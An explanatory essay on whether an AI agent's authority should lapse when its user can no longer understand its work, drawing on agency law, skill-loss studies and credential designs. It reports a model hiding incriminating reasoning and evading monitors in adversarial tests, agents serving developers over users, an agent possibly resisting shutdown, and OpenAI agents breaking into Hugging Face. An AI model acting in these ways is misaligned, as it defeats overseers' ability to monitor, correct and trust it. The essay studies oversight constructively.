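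Using an AI assistant can also improve how people perform without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of such experiments, describes one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an assistant modestly raised scores on a later test without AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had it.

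There is fairly good evidence that delegating a task can stop people from learning it, but little evidence that experts lose what they already know. Helen, who priced boiler repairs for 20 years before she had an agent, may lose that skill more slowly than the headlines about "deskilling" suggest. A landlord who starts out with an agent may never learn what a boiler repair costs.

Either of them could easily overestimate her own ability. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, some of them with AI help, and their performance with the AI overstated how well they later did alone. When they later worked without help, those who had asked for it solved 3.42 items a minute and the others solved 3.86. The participants chose whether to ask, so the help may not have caused the gap. But a user whose flats are running smoothly gets little warning if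 she can no longer run them herself.

### Records that do not show why the agent acted

Helen's agent drops a plumber she has used for years and hires one who charges $80 more per visit. The records contain only an email to each plumber and a payment. The old plumber may have been unavailable, a tenant may have complained about him, or the agent may have misread a review. Helen knows plumbers and has time to look into it, but she can't tell whether the decision was sensible without knowing the agent's reason.

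Martina never had access to Juan's thoughts either. Principals have always relied on receipts, questions, some knowledge of the agent's character, and his fear of being sued or disgraced. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that these conventional methods will work as well on AI agents. He argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail with agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale.

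Martina had no written record of Juan's reasoning, but many current AI models work through a task in written steps before they act. Developers can read this text, called a chain of thought, or have another program scan it for signs of trouble, though it is an imperfect guide to why a model acted.

That advantage may be shrinking. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In some tests it escaped the company's monitors. Most of this evidence comes from adversarial tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so we can infer little from it about how often an ordinary user's agent hides anything.

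OpenAI also reports that Astra is better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. If the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, fewer flags could mean better behaviour, reasoning that reveals less, or both. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favour Astra, so better behaviour is the more likely explanation for at least part of the drop.

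Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that monitoring chains of thought "has no good substitute now", The Stack reports. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting and extending its more efficient design until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Even if Helen keeps every receipt and studies plumbing, whether her agent's records contain usable reasons will depend on how its developer built the model, and she has no say in that.

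### Which losses can be reversed

| Cause | What would reverse it | Who can do it | What may remain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many actions | More time, fewer tasks for the agent, or a helper who reads | The user, within days | Little, if the old records still exist |
| Work beyond her expertise | Learning the basics, or paying an expert to check | The user, within weeks or at a price | Deadlines that passed before anyone competent looked |
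| Disuse | Practice without the AI | The user, probably over months | Unknown, because the studies above did not follow people through a recovery |
| Records without reasons | Models and logs that give reasons people can read | The developer | The reasons for past actions, if nothing recorded them |

Helen may not know which of these problems she has, because with any of them she reaches the end of the month without finding an error. She could find out by borrowing the method of the permission experiment. A friend who knows the business adds ten false entries to last month's records, such as a payment for a repair that never happened or an unlawful deduction from a deposit. Helen checks the records once at her usual speed, then again with a free afternoon and a warning that some entries are false.

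If she catches two the first time and nine the second, she needs more time or fewer records. If she still catches only two, more time will not help, and she needs lessons, practice or an accountant. The friend can look at which ones she missed. Missed repair bills that she would have recognized as false two years ago suggest that she is out of practice. If she missed tax entries that she never understood, she needs an expert. If neither Helen nor the friend can tell whether the agent had a good reason for a genuine entry, the problem is in the records.

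## Whether loss of understanding should end an AI agent's authority

In 1839 Chief Justice Parker held that Mrs. Foss lost her authority, partly because her husband could no longer supervise her. Helen is awake and sane, but she can no longer tell whether her AI agent runs her flats well, and the agent still has her email and her bank account. Parker's reasoning suggests that some of its authority should end too:

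1. A principal's delegation justifies what her agent does partly because she can still assess his work, instruct him and revoke his authority.
2. Helen can no longer assess her agent's work.
3. She can still instruct the agent and revoke its access, but she does both less well, because she doesn't know what to correct or when to stop it.
4. Her delegation therefore justifies less of what the agent does than it did when she could follow the work.
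5. The agent's access has stayed the same or grown.

If this is right, the agent now has more authority than Helen's delegation justifies, and some of that authority should end unless something else justifies the excess.

The three abilities in the first premise come from the Restatement of 2006, whose comment on control presupposes that a principal keeps them throughout. But the comment is about human agents, and Helen has not lost her legal capacity. Under the Restatement, only a person or an organization can be an agent, so her AI agent has no actual authority in the legal sense, only the permission and passwords she gave it. The question is therefore whether her permission should lapse for a reason similar to the one behind the common-law rule.

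### How far agency law has been taken

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. They rely on technical limits, training that would make an AI agent loyal to its user, and explanations of what the agent has done or is about to do. They don't apply agency law to AI directly, because software can't agree to serve anyone and doesn't fear penalties.

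They quote the Restatement's comment on the three abilities in a footnote, but only to support the point that the power to dismiss an agent helps a principal manage that agent. They don't ask what should happen when a user keeps that power but can no longer assess the agent. Their proposals mostly assume that a user can judge an explanation once she has it.

Kolt comes closer to the argument when he observes that a principal often hires an agent because she lacks some skill, and that the same lack stops her from checking his work. He concludes that human oversight isn't enough on its own for AI agents. He also cites section 3.09(2) of the Restatement, under which an agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead him to conclude that the principal would no longer consent to his acting for her. That rule might seem to end the authority of Helen's agent.

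Suppose Helen said at the start that she would read everything the agent did, but she hasn't opened any records for six months. A careful human agent might stop and ask whether she still wants him to carry on. But she may be pleased with how things are going, and because the rule depends on what she would want, it leaves the agent of a contented but uninformed principal in place. The rule also relies on the agent to draw the right conclusion. Kolt notes that how to find out what an AI system "knows" is still an open scientific question.

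Kolt proposes legal liability and better visibility, including labels that identify AI agents, logs of their actions and more access for outside auditors. The visibility measures would help whoever checks the agents. Neither he nor Desai and Riedl propose that a user's loss of understanding should itself end an agent's authority.

### A competent user with an off switch

Helen's position differs from Martina's in several ways, some of which weaken the case for ending the agent's authority while others strengthen it.

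| Question | Martina | Helen | Effect on the case for ending the agent's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she stop the agent? | No | Yes | Weakens it |
| How much of her judgement has she lost? | Most of it | Her judgement of the agent's work | Weakens it |
| Can she recover? | Probably not | Often, with time or lessons | Weakens it |
| What caused the loss? | Illness | Possibly the delegation itself | Strengthens it |
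| Who answers for wrongdoing? | Juan, in court | Perhaps a company | Strengthens it |
| Who could check in her place? | A guardian or a relative | An expert, if one can follow the work | Depends on the work |
| What marks the loss? | A doctor's letter or a court finding | Nothing official | Makes any rule harder to apply |

The most obvious objection, in the first row, is that Helen is a competent adult who can switch the agent off at any time. The sailor's agent kept his authority for a year although nobody checked his books, and the common law would not have overruled the sailor for his own good.

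But the sailor could still judge the books when he got home, so his silence counted as consent. Suppose one agent overpays Helen's contractors by $600 a month and another makes no mistakes. If she can't tell them apart, she will keep whichever one she has, so keeping it is no evidence that it does good work. It is still some evidence that she accepts the risk, as people do when they put their savings into a fund they don't understand.

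Stopping the agent also becomes harder. If Helen stops it on Friday, she has to answer the tenants of 30 flats on Monday without having read two years of correspondence. Kolt similarly notes that stopping an AI agent in a high-stakes setting may cause large losses. Helen can still dismiss the agent as freely as before, but she would now need a much better reason to do so.

The objection seems right about a user who knows she can't follow the work and decides to continue anyway. Martina could make that choice only in advance, while Helen can make it today and change her mind next week. The objection is much weaker for a user who believes she is still supervising. Her consent resembles that of Daniel, who had forgotten that his neighbour still held a power of attorney.

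### Surgeons and trustees

The first premise also seems too strong. If authority depended on the principal's ability to judge the work, it would be hard to justify hiring any expert. A patient can't assess her surgeon's technique, and few people who hire a tax accountant could find his mistakes.

The law gives these people authority because somebody else can judge them. A regulator licenses the surgeon, colleagues watch him work, and another surgeon can testify against him if the patient sues. The patient also agrees to only one operation, whereas Helen's agent has open-ended access. Trustees are a closer comparison, since they may manage somebody's money for decades. Desai and Riedl note that trustees and company directors have more power than ordinary agents, and that the people they serve have less control over them. In exchange, trustees owe strict duties that a court can enforce.

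So the first premise should be amended to say that delegation can justify an agent's acts if the principal or a suitable substitute can assess them. Helen never understood tax, and that does little harm if an accountant reads the return before the agent files it. It matters much more that she has stopped following the repairs, because she was the only person checking them.

An agent's authority may remain fully justified after a user loses her understanding, provided that someone else checks the agent's work. But a user who never understood the work, and has nobody to check it, is in no better position than one who has lost her understanding.

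### An agent that nobody can punish

Even if nobody checks on Juan, he knows that his sister might one day sue him. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) points out that human agents face financial and even criminal penalties while software agents do not. An AI agent owes Helen no duty that a court could enforce against it, and it has no money to pay her.

Training AI agents to care about penalties could make matters worse. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who argues that a program that valued its own money would acquire the conflicts of interest agency law tries to prevent. Kolt adds that an agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

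Helen may be able to sue a company instead. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, after the chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline didn't offer. But that case protected a customer from a business that used the software, whereas Helen uses the software herself. Desai and Riedl also expect the terms of service for AI agents to disclaim any promise that the agents will work perfectly, as software terms do now.

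Software does have one advantage over Juan in that other people's computers can restrict it. AI agents usually act through application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels a bank or shop provides for other programs to send it requests. If Helen's bank refuses any payment from the agent above $500, the agent can't exceed the limit through that channel, however it interprets its instructions. Desai and Riedl think such limits can restrain software more firmly than the law restrains human agents. They also think developers can program software to report to its user, leaving it much less room to disobey than a person has.

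A payment limit prevents only harms that someone can specify in advance. Desai and Riedl describe a user who tells an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent buys one for $350, although another seller has the identical model for $300, perhaps because the agent's developer earns a commission from the first seller. The purchase follows the user's instruction, so the bank has no reason to refuse it. Only someone who knows the market would notice that the agent had wasted $50.

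This kind of disloyalty could come from the developer's own rules. Under OpenAI's February 2025 specification, its models were to follow the platform's instructions first, then those of the developer who built the product, then the user's. There are good reasons for this order, such as letting a company stop users from doing harm. But Helen would need to understand the agent's work quite well to notice when it served someone else.

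### When the agent causes the loss

Unlike Juan, who did not cause his mother's dementia, an AI agent may help cause its user to lose the understanding needed to supervise it, because a user who delegates a task stops practising it. However, there is little evidence so far that experts forget what they knew.

If an agent does erode its user's skill, her consent carries less weight. When Helen first gave the agent access, she could compare its work with her own. Two years later, she may be happy to continue mainly because she no longer sees its mistakes. If Juan had spent two years persuading his mother not to open her statements, a court would give little weight to her satisfaction with him. For the same reason, Helen's approval is poor evidence that the AI agent is doing its job well, even if the agent never intended to weaken her skill.

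However, Helen can reverse her loss of understanding by pricing some repairs herself each month. This is a reason to keep her in practice while she still has the agent and not to treat the loss as permanent.

A skill is harder to recover when a whole trade is losing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls one cause "anticipatory disinvestment". When people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to train for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people increases the need for AI. If young accountants stop learning to prepare returns by hand, Helen may eventually struggle to find one who can check the returns her agent prepares.

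### When outsiders cannot follow the work either

A guardian who takes over Martina's affairs can understand them. Juan's accounts contain groceries, care fees and a house sale, and any competent bookkeeper could find the missing money. The same is true of Helen's flats for now, since another landlord could review the repairs and an accountant could review the tax.

For other AI work, there may be nobody who can take over the checking. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. An agent that rewrites a large company's software in a week may produce more code than the company's engineers can read in a year, so replacing the user with an outside expert would achieve little.

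People can still judge some of this work by its results, as when a company checks whether its software passes a test its engineers wrote themselves. But this misses harms the test doesn't measure, such as a security flaw nobody has exploited yet. Kolt discusses using other AI systems as monitors, which could keep up with the volume of work. He calls the approach promising but potentially perilous, because the monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents, and people who trust the monitors may rely more heavily on AI agents before anyone notices the failures.

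The argument for ending an AI agent's authority is strongest when neither the user nor anyone else can assess its work. But AI agents may also be most useful for this kind of work, and stopping them would have drawbacks too.

Even after these replies, a user's loss of understanding seems to weaken the case for an agent's authority over work that no competent person or reliable test checks, especially where mistakes are hard to undo. But it doesn't seem to justify, by itself, taking the agent away from someone who knows she is in this position and wants to keep the agent.

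### A perfectly loyal agent

So far, supervision has mattered because an agent may steal, serve its developer or make mistakes. Suppose that Helen's agent is fully competent and its only aim is to do what Helen wants. She would then seem to gain nothing by reading its records, and her loss of understanding would seem harmless.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, quoted by Kolt, wrote in 1960 that if we can't interfere with a machine once we have started it, we had better be quite sure that we have given it the purpose we really want. Even a perfectly loyal agent may not meet that condition, because a purpose that was right two years ago may be wrong now.

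When Helen set up the agent, she told it to charge the market rent. Since then, a tenant of 11 years has been widowed, and Helen would rather not raise his rent. If she still read the agent's letters before it sent them, she would stop one raising his rent by 12%. Without her review, the agent has only her old instruction and its guesses about what she wants now, so even a loyal agent might send the letter.

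Helen may also have no wish about the matter until she sees the letter. People often find out what they want by looking at a particular case and disliking it. If a developer offers to buy one of her buildings and demolish it, and she has never considered such a sale, the agent can't simply follow her wishes, because she doesn't have any yet.

The agent could predict what she would decide. If 40 such questions came up each month and it predicted her answer correctly 95% of the time, it would go against her on about two of them. For most questions this would hardly matter, since she doesn't care, for example, which brand of boiler filter she owns. But she might care a great deal about the building. Even if the agent correctly predicted that she would sell it, it would have sold the building without her deciding to.

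Kolt describes proposals to train "humble" AI agents, which are uncertain about what their principals want and therefore more likely to ask for clarification. Asking would help Helen with the widower's rent, because she understands the question. It helps less when she has to rely on the agent to explain the choice, because its description of the options may settle her answer. The agent will then always look loyal when it carries out her wishes, even though it helped to form them.

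Helen therefore doesn't need to guard against a perfectly loyal agent, but she still has to make some decisions herself. This is a good reason for the agent to consult her about things she cares about, but only a weak reason to end its authority, because she can say how she wants her tenants treated without understanding every invoice.

The example also assumes that the agent is loyal, which Helen can't verify. Her records would look equally tidy if the agent were slightly disloyal, and once she no longer understands the work, she needs other evidence to tell the difference.

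### Many loyal agents at once

Even if every user's agent is loyal, people might still lose control of what the agents do together. Suppose that 200 landlords in one town each tell an AI agent to advertise empty flats at 1% above last month's average. If all the agents do so, advertised rents rise by 1% a month, or nearly 13% in a year. No landlord chose that result, and some may hate it. A landlord could fully understand her own agent and still be unable to stop the increase by switching that agent off.

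Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument on a much larger scale. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output goes to workers. If AI replaces most human labour, people will have less money to spend and less power to withhold their work. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies may also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

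Competition would push everyone toward less human oversight, because a firm that insists on close oversight may lose customers to one that lets its AI agents act alone. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that it is not enough to align individual AI systems, that is, to make them do what their designers intend.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, objects that Kulveit and colleagues seem to treat handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, that aligned AI could make better decisions than they do and increase their effective control, and that refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake.

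The reply is right that doing a task yourself is not the same as controlling the result. Helen had little control over her taxes when she filled in the forms wrongly every year. A good agent might also notice that the town's rents were rising and warn her. But the reply's argument depends on the AI being aligned, and someone has to check that.

It is also unclear whether aligned agents could solve problems that their users share. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of its authors writes that even fully aligned personal AI representatives might not, though he is not certain. He imagines local governments in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might race to commit to threats that make a settlement impossible. He thinks the main question is whether such problems become easier or harder to solve when everybody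 gets smarter together.

This larger argument gives people a reason to understand what AI agents do collectively, even when each agent is loyal. But it gives Helen little reason to end her own agent's authority, because the other 199 landlords' agents would keep operating. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the remedy has to apply to many users at once.

### Whether an AI summary restores understanding

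Helen can't read the agent's 400 actions a month, but she might be able to supervise it again if an AI system summarises them in one page that she can read.

The Uniform Power of Attorney Act offers some support for this, since its test for incapacity takes account of technological assistance. That test doesn't apply to Helen, but the same idea seems reasonable here. Company directors routinely rely on summaries, and if Helen can judge the agent well from one, it would be odd to say she doesn't understand its work because she couldn't have worked through the raw records.

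Whether a summary helps Helen assess the agent's work depends on what it contains. She might learn that the agent returned three deposits in full and kept $300 from a fourth for cleaning, and that the tenant disputes the charge. If the photographs are attached, she can look at them and decide whether $300 is fair. If she learns only that the agent handled all deposits correctly, she can assess that conclusion no better than before.

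If an AI agent writes the summary of its own work, as Juan might explain his own payments to his mother, it could mislead Helen without meaning to. If it has wrongly entered an $18,000 roof as a repair, its summary will list $18,000 of repairs. The summary accurately reports what the agent entered, and Helen will probably approve it.

Desai and Riedl warn that users may take false comfort in simply being given an explanation, which may not match how the system reached its decision. They still see value in explanations, especially before an agent acts. In one of their examples, a user tells an AI agent that a document is urgent and must arrive by nine the next morning. The agent chooses a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. If the agent first explained that it had put speed ahead of cost because the user set no price limit, the user could set one.

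Such an explanation would help Helen too. If the agent told her it was about to raise the widower's rent because she had asked for market rents, she could change the instruction. So even a summary written by the agent can help her work out what she wants and instruct the agent. The summary can't serve as an independent check on the agent's work, because it will repeat any mistake the agent hasn't noticed.

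A separate AI system would be a better author, though it may make some of the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent makes four errors in a month and the second system usually catches half of all errors. Helen might expect it to catch two, but it can catch at most one if three of the four come from a rule on deposits that both systems misread.

She could test whether summaries help by having a friend plant false entries in the records, as before, and counting how many she finds from the summary alone. If the agent summarises its own work, this test would overstate how useful the summaries are. The agent might easily spot a payment the friend invented but miss the mistake about the roof, because it made that mistake itself. A fairer test would include errors that the agent made and an accountant later found.

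## Ending, continuing or delaying an AI agent's authority

The law has given three answers to the question of what should happen when a principal can no longer supervise her agent. Developers could build any of them into an AI agent:

- Under a lapse rule, modelled on the ordinary power of attorney, Helen's agent loses its access when she stops understanding its work.
- Under a continuation rule, modelled on the durable power, it keeps its access because she agreed to that at the start.
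- Under a trigger rule, modelled on the springing power, it starts with narrow access and gains more when a defined event occurs.

These applications to AI agents are inferences from the law. The trigger rule also needs an event, and in the closest equivalent to a springing power, that event would be Helen's failure to respond. The agent would draft payments and letters for her to approve, and could act alone if she didn't answer for 14 days.

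### Helen's year

Suppose Helen reads the agent's monthly reports for three months, stops in month 4, and doesn't look at the accounts again until the end of month 12. For the table, we also assume that she doesn't step in and that, under the lapse rule, something detects at once that she has stopped reading the reports.

| Month | Event | Lapse rule | Continuation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The agent's records start to overstate a cleaning firm's bill by $600 a month | The firm gets nothing, not even what Helen owes it | The agent overpays by $4,800 by the end of the year |
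| 7 | A boiler fails | The tenant's email goes unanswered | A plumber comes the same day |
| 8 | The buildings insurance falls due | The policy may end | The agent renews it |
| 9 | The records credit one tenant's rent to the wrong flat | Nothing happens to him | The agent gives him notice for arrears he doesn't owe, and he moves out |

The lapse rule prevents both of the agent's mistakes, but it also stops everything the agent was doing well. If the insurance ends, Helen has to pay for the next burst pipe herself. Her tenants, who didn't choose the agent, go without hot water.

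These losses are easier to avoid than the ones a family faced when an ordinary power lapsed. Foss was unconscious and could not have appointed anyone else, but Helen can answer a message on the day her agent stops, and a stopped agent is harder to ignore than a monthly report. She might lose a weekend to catching up. The losses would be serious if she ignored the message too, or was in hospital when it arrived.

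The continuation rule keeps the flats running, but it is hard to justify relying on Helen's January agreement to it when she, unlike Martina, can still give a fresh answer in month 4.

The trigger rule can go wrong in either direction. In month 2, Helen walks in the mountains for 16 days without a phone signal. On day 15 the agent gains the power to act alone, and it renews a lease that she had meant to end. Her judgement was fine, but she couldn't be reached. The agent also keeps its wider authority after she returns, unless somebody has written a rule for her return.

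From month 4 Helen has the opposite problem. If she approves every request without reading it, the 14-day period never starts. The overpayments and the notice to the tenant go out with her approval, and the records make her look like a careful landlord. If she stops approving requests too, a decision about the boiler can be delayed for up to two weeks, and then the agent gets its widest powers when nobody is watching it. Widening the agent's powers this way makes little sense for Helen because, unlike Martina, she can still act for herself.

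Evidence that the agent does good work would be a better trigger for expanding its authority. An accountant could review three months of the agent's payments and raise its limit from $500 to $2,000 if he found no serious mistakes. Helen's silence would then have no effect on the limit. The evidence would still cover only the kinds of work the accountant had checked.

### How authenticated delegation works

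Under any of these rules, Helen's bank has to know what the agent may do today. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose credentials that would tell it. They build on two widely used internet standards. OAuth 2.0 lets one service use another on a person's behalf, as when a calendar reads her itinerary from an airline, and OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who she is. For Helen it would work like this:

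1. She logs in with an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed token (a small file that other computers can verify) confirming who she is.
2. She registers the agent with the provider. A second token gives the agent a unique identifier and can describe its abilities and limits.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It sets out what the agent may do, for example pay up to $500 from the repairs account. It also gives an expiry date, or an address where the bank can check whether she has withdrawn her permission.
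4. The agent presents the token to the bank, which checks the signature and the permission before it lets the payment through.
5. To withdraw the permission early, Helen revokes the token, and a bank that checks will then refuse the agent.

Credentials of this kind would have helped Martina when she dismissed Juan on a Monday and he paid a roofer the next day, because the bank could have looked up the revocation. South and colleagues similarly expect that outsiders would need apparent authority less if they could verify actual authority.

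Limits on accounts and folders are the most reliable part of the design because, like the bank's $500 limit, they hold whatever the agent tries to do. Limits on tasks are harder to write. Helen could type "pay for repairs but leave the deposits alone", and an AI model would turn that into formal rules for her to review. But South and colleagues warn that reviewers may miss subtle translation errors, particularly in long sets of rules, and that instructions can stop fitting as circumstances change. A user who has lost track of the work would have trouble catching either problem.

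### Why a valid credential does not show understanding

The delegation token proves that Helen signed it. If it hasn't expired and she hasn't revoked it, the bank's check gives the same result in month 9, when she has read nothing for five months, as in month 2. OAuth is meant to work this way. South and colleagues explain that one key requirement was that access could continue while the user was absent. An OAuth permission with no early expiry date therefore works much like a durable power.

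In late 2026, Blycha, Myint and colleagues argued in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that an agent has technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They propose a registry that ties each AI system to an identified legal person, together with legal instruments that software can apply as the agent acts. The registry would make it easier for the tenant who wrongly received notice to learn whom to sue. But it would not show that Helen had stopped reading, because an entry naming her as the responsible person would still be correct.

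*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes ending an agent's mandate (its revocable authority to act for someone) from shutting the agent down. Different parties can hold these two powers, as when a customer controls the mandate and a vendor runs the software. The paper is theoretical, but the distinction is useful for a lapse rule. Helen's agent could lose its authority to pay anyone and still be running on Monday morning to help her find the plumber's invoice.

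A token could carry some evidence of Helen's understanding if it included the date she last passed a check on the agent's work. The bank might then accept any valid token for a $300 repair but require a check within the last 90 days for a $5,000 payment. South and colleagues allow for extra information in the token, but this use of it is an inference.

### What a workable rule would need

A lapse rule needs a way to measure the principal's understanding. Software can record whether Helen opened a report, but that is weak evidence of what she took in. A friend's ten false entries would measure it better, although with only ten entries chance affects the result. If the pass mark is seven, a landlord who recognises 80% of errors would fail about one test in eight, and one who recognises only half would pass about one in six. If the agent's authority ends after two failures in a row, the first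 landlord would lose her agent after two tests only about 1.5% of the time, but the second would still keep hers about 31% of the time. Requiring a second failure therefore makes it less likely that a capable principal loses her agent and more likely that an agent continues without adequate supervision, a trade-off that also applies to the doctors' letters for a springing power.

An expiry date removes the need to detect when the principal's understanding fails. The agent's access ends each quarter unless Helen renews it, and before renewing she has to answer questions about the largest payments, the deposits the agent kept and any tenancy it ended. Since 1987, by contrast, American uniform acts have treated the age of a durable power as irrelevant. That suits a principal who can't sign again, but Helen can still renew the agent's access. If she renews at the end of month 3 and ignores the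 request at the end of month 6, the agent overpays the cleaners by $1,200 instead of $4,800.

If the agent has a narrow mode, it could keep paying existing bills at their usual amounts, order emergency repairs up to a fixed sum and tell tenants that Helen will deal with everything else. The boiler would get fixed and the insurance would stay in force. The nearest legal model is section 3.08 of the 2006 Restatement, under which Juan could lose his authority over the house but keep it over the gas bill. However, an agent in narrow mode would still pay the cleaning bill, because by month 7 the extra $600 looks usual.

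Some acts should need Helen's express permission even while she is reading everything, as gifts do under the 2006 Act. These might include ending a tenancy, selling or borrowing against a building, and signing a contract for longer than a year. A bank can enforce a rule about payments, but an email provider can't easily tell a notice to leave from a rent reminder, so Helen might have to keep formal notices in a separate system that the agent can't reach.

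Finally, somebody other than Helen should be able to suspend the agent. Her accountant could compare a sample of payments with the invoices, find the cleaning firm's extra $600 and freeze payments to the firm until Helen decides what to do. He would not need the power to give the agent new instructions. A power to suspend follows Virginia's 1954 Act and avoids the delay under section 108 of the 2006 Act, which makes a guardian wait for a judge.

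| Part | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Test of understanding | An inference from the law's need to establish incapacity; Anthropic planted dangerous commands as an experiment, not as a condition of access |
| Expiry date | South and colleagues propose it for credentials; renewal that depends on answering questions is an inference |
| Narrow mode | An inference from section 3.08 |
| Express permission | An inference from the 2006 Act, though South and colleagues propose asking the user before high-risk steps |
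| Reviewer who can suspend | An inference from the Virginia Act; AI companies have begun to admit outside reviewers, on other terms |

Developers have also built ways to stop an agent by force. Blycha and colleagues describe a platform from the chip company NVIDIA that confines each agent and can use separate hardware to quarantine one that tries to escape. The platform detects escape attempts, but Helen's agent could make every mistake in the table without trying to escape.

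### The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for such assessors. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the principles included time for the company to fix problems before publication.

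Anthropic has so far gone further. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing biological and chemical risks, needs approval to publish.

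METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. METR had reviewed the company's risk reports before, so these two reviews are weak evidence of what the new access has added.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four will see some source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the work. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them.

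Critics think this falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programmes exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but notes that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. The critics seem right that the pilot does less than Altman promised, though it could expand.

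Compared with Helen's accountant, METR's team at Anthropic has plenty of skill and information, and it can embarrass the company publicly. The reported terms cover access and publication, but they do not include a power to suspend a model.

The evaluators' independence is also less secure than the accountant's. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike those banks, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Helen would hesitate to rely on an accountant whom her agent's developer had chosen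 and paid.

Skilled reviewers can also have too much to read, which was the first of Helen's problems, and delegate as she did. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside investigators had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

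These evaluators also couldn't replace Helen's accountant. They study models and a company's practices, and METR's team can't see customer data, so nobody at Anthropic's offices will notice that one tenant's rent went to the wrong flat. Helen could learn little about her own agent even from a good result for the model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are very hard to extend beyond the settings tested.

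### Cost, privacy and renewal without reading

If Helen's accountant charges $100 an hour and spends three hours a quarter on the agent's records, she pays $1,200 a year. That is worth paying to avoid most of a $4,800 loss and a wrongful notice, but in a year without serious mistakes she gets only reassurance. For someone whose agent orders groceries, the same review would cost more than any likely error. The requirements should therefore depend on how much an agent can spend and how hard its acts are to undo. South and colleagues point out a smaller burden, that users may have to sign in separately to authorise the agent with each service. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks who will pay the developers' evaluators.

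Reviewing the agent's work can also expose other people's private information. Tenants write to Helen's agent about illness, divorce and lost jobs, and they never agreed to let her accountant read those messages. He could start with payments and invoices and open messages only where a payment looks odd, but he would then miss an unkind letter that involved no money. The agent's credentials raise a separate privacy concern because an identity provider that handles every login can track which services the agent uses. South and colleagues suggest giving the agent a different pseudonym for each service, though this makes the system more complicated.

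Users who renew without reading are a harder problem. They might come to approve a quarterly renewal out of habit, an example of what South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue". Questions about the largest payments would stop Helen from renewing with a single tap, but she could ask the agent for the answers. If a developer made the questions hard enough to prevent this, some customers would switch to a competitor that didn't ask any.

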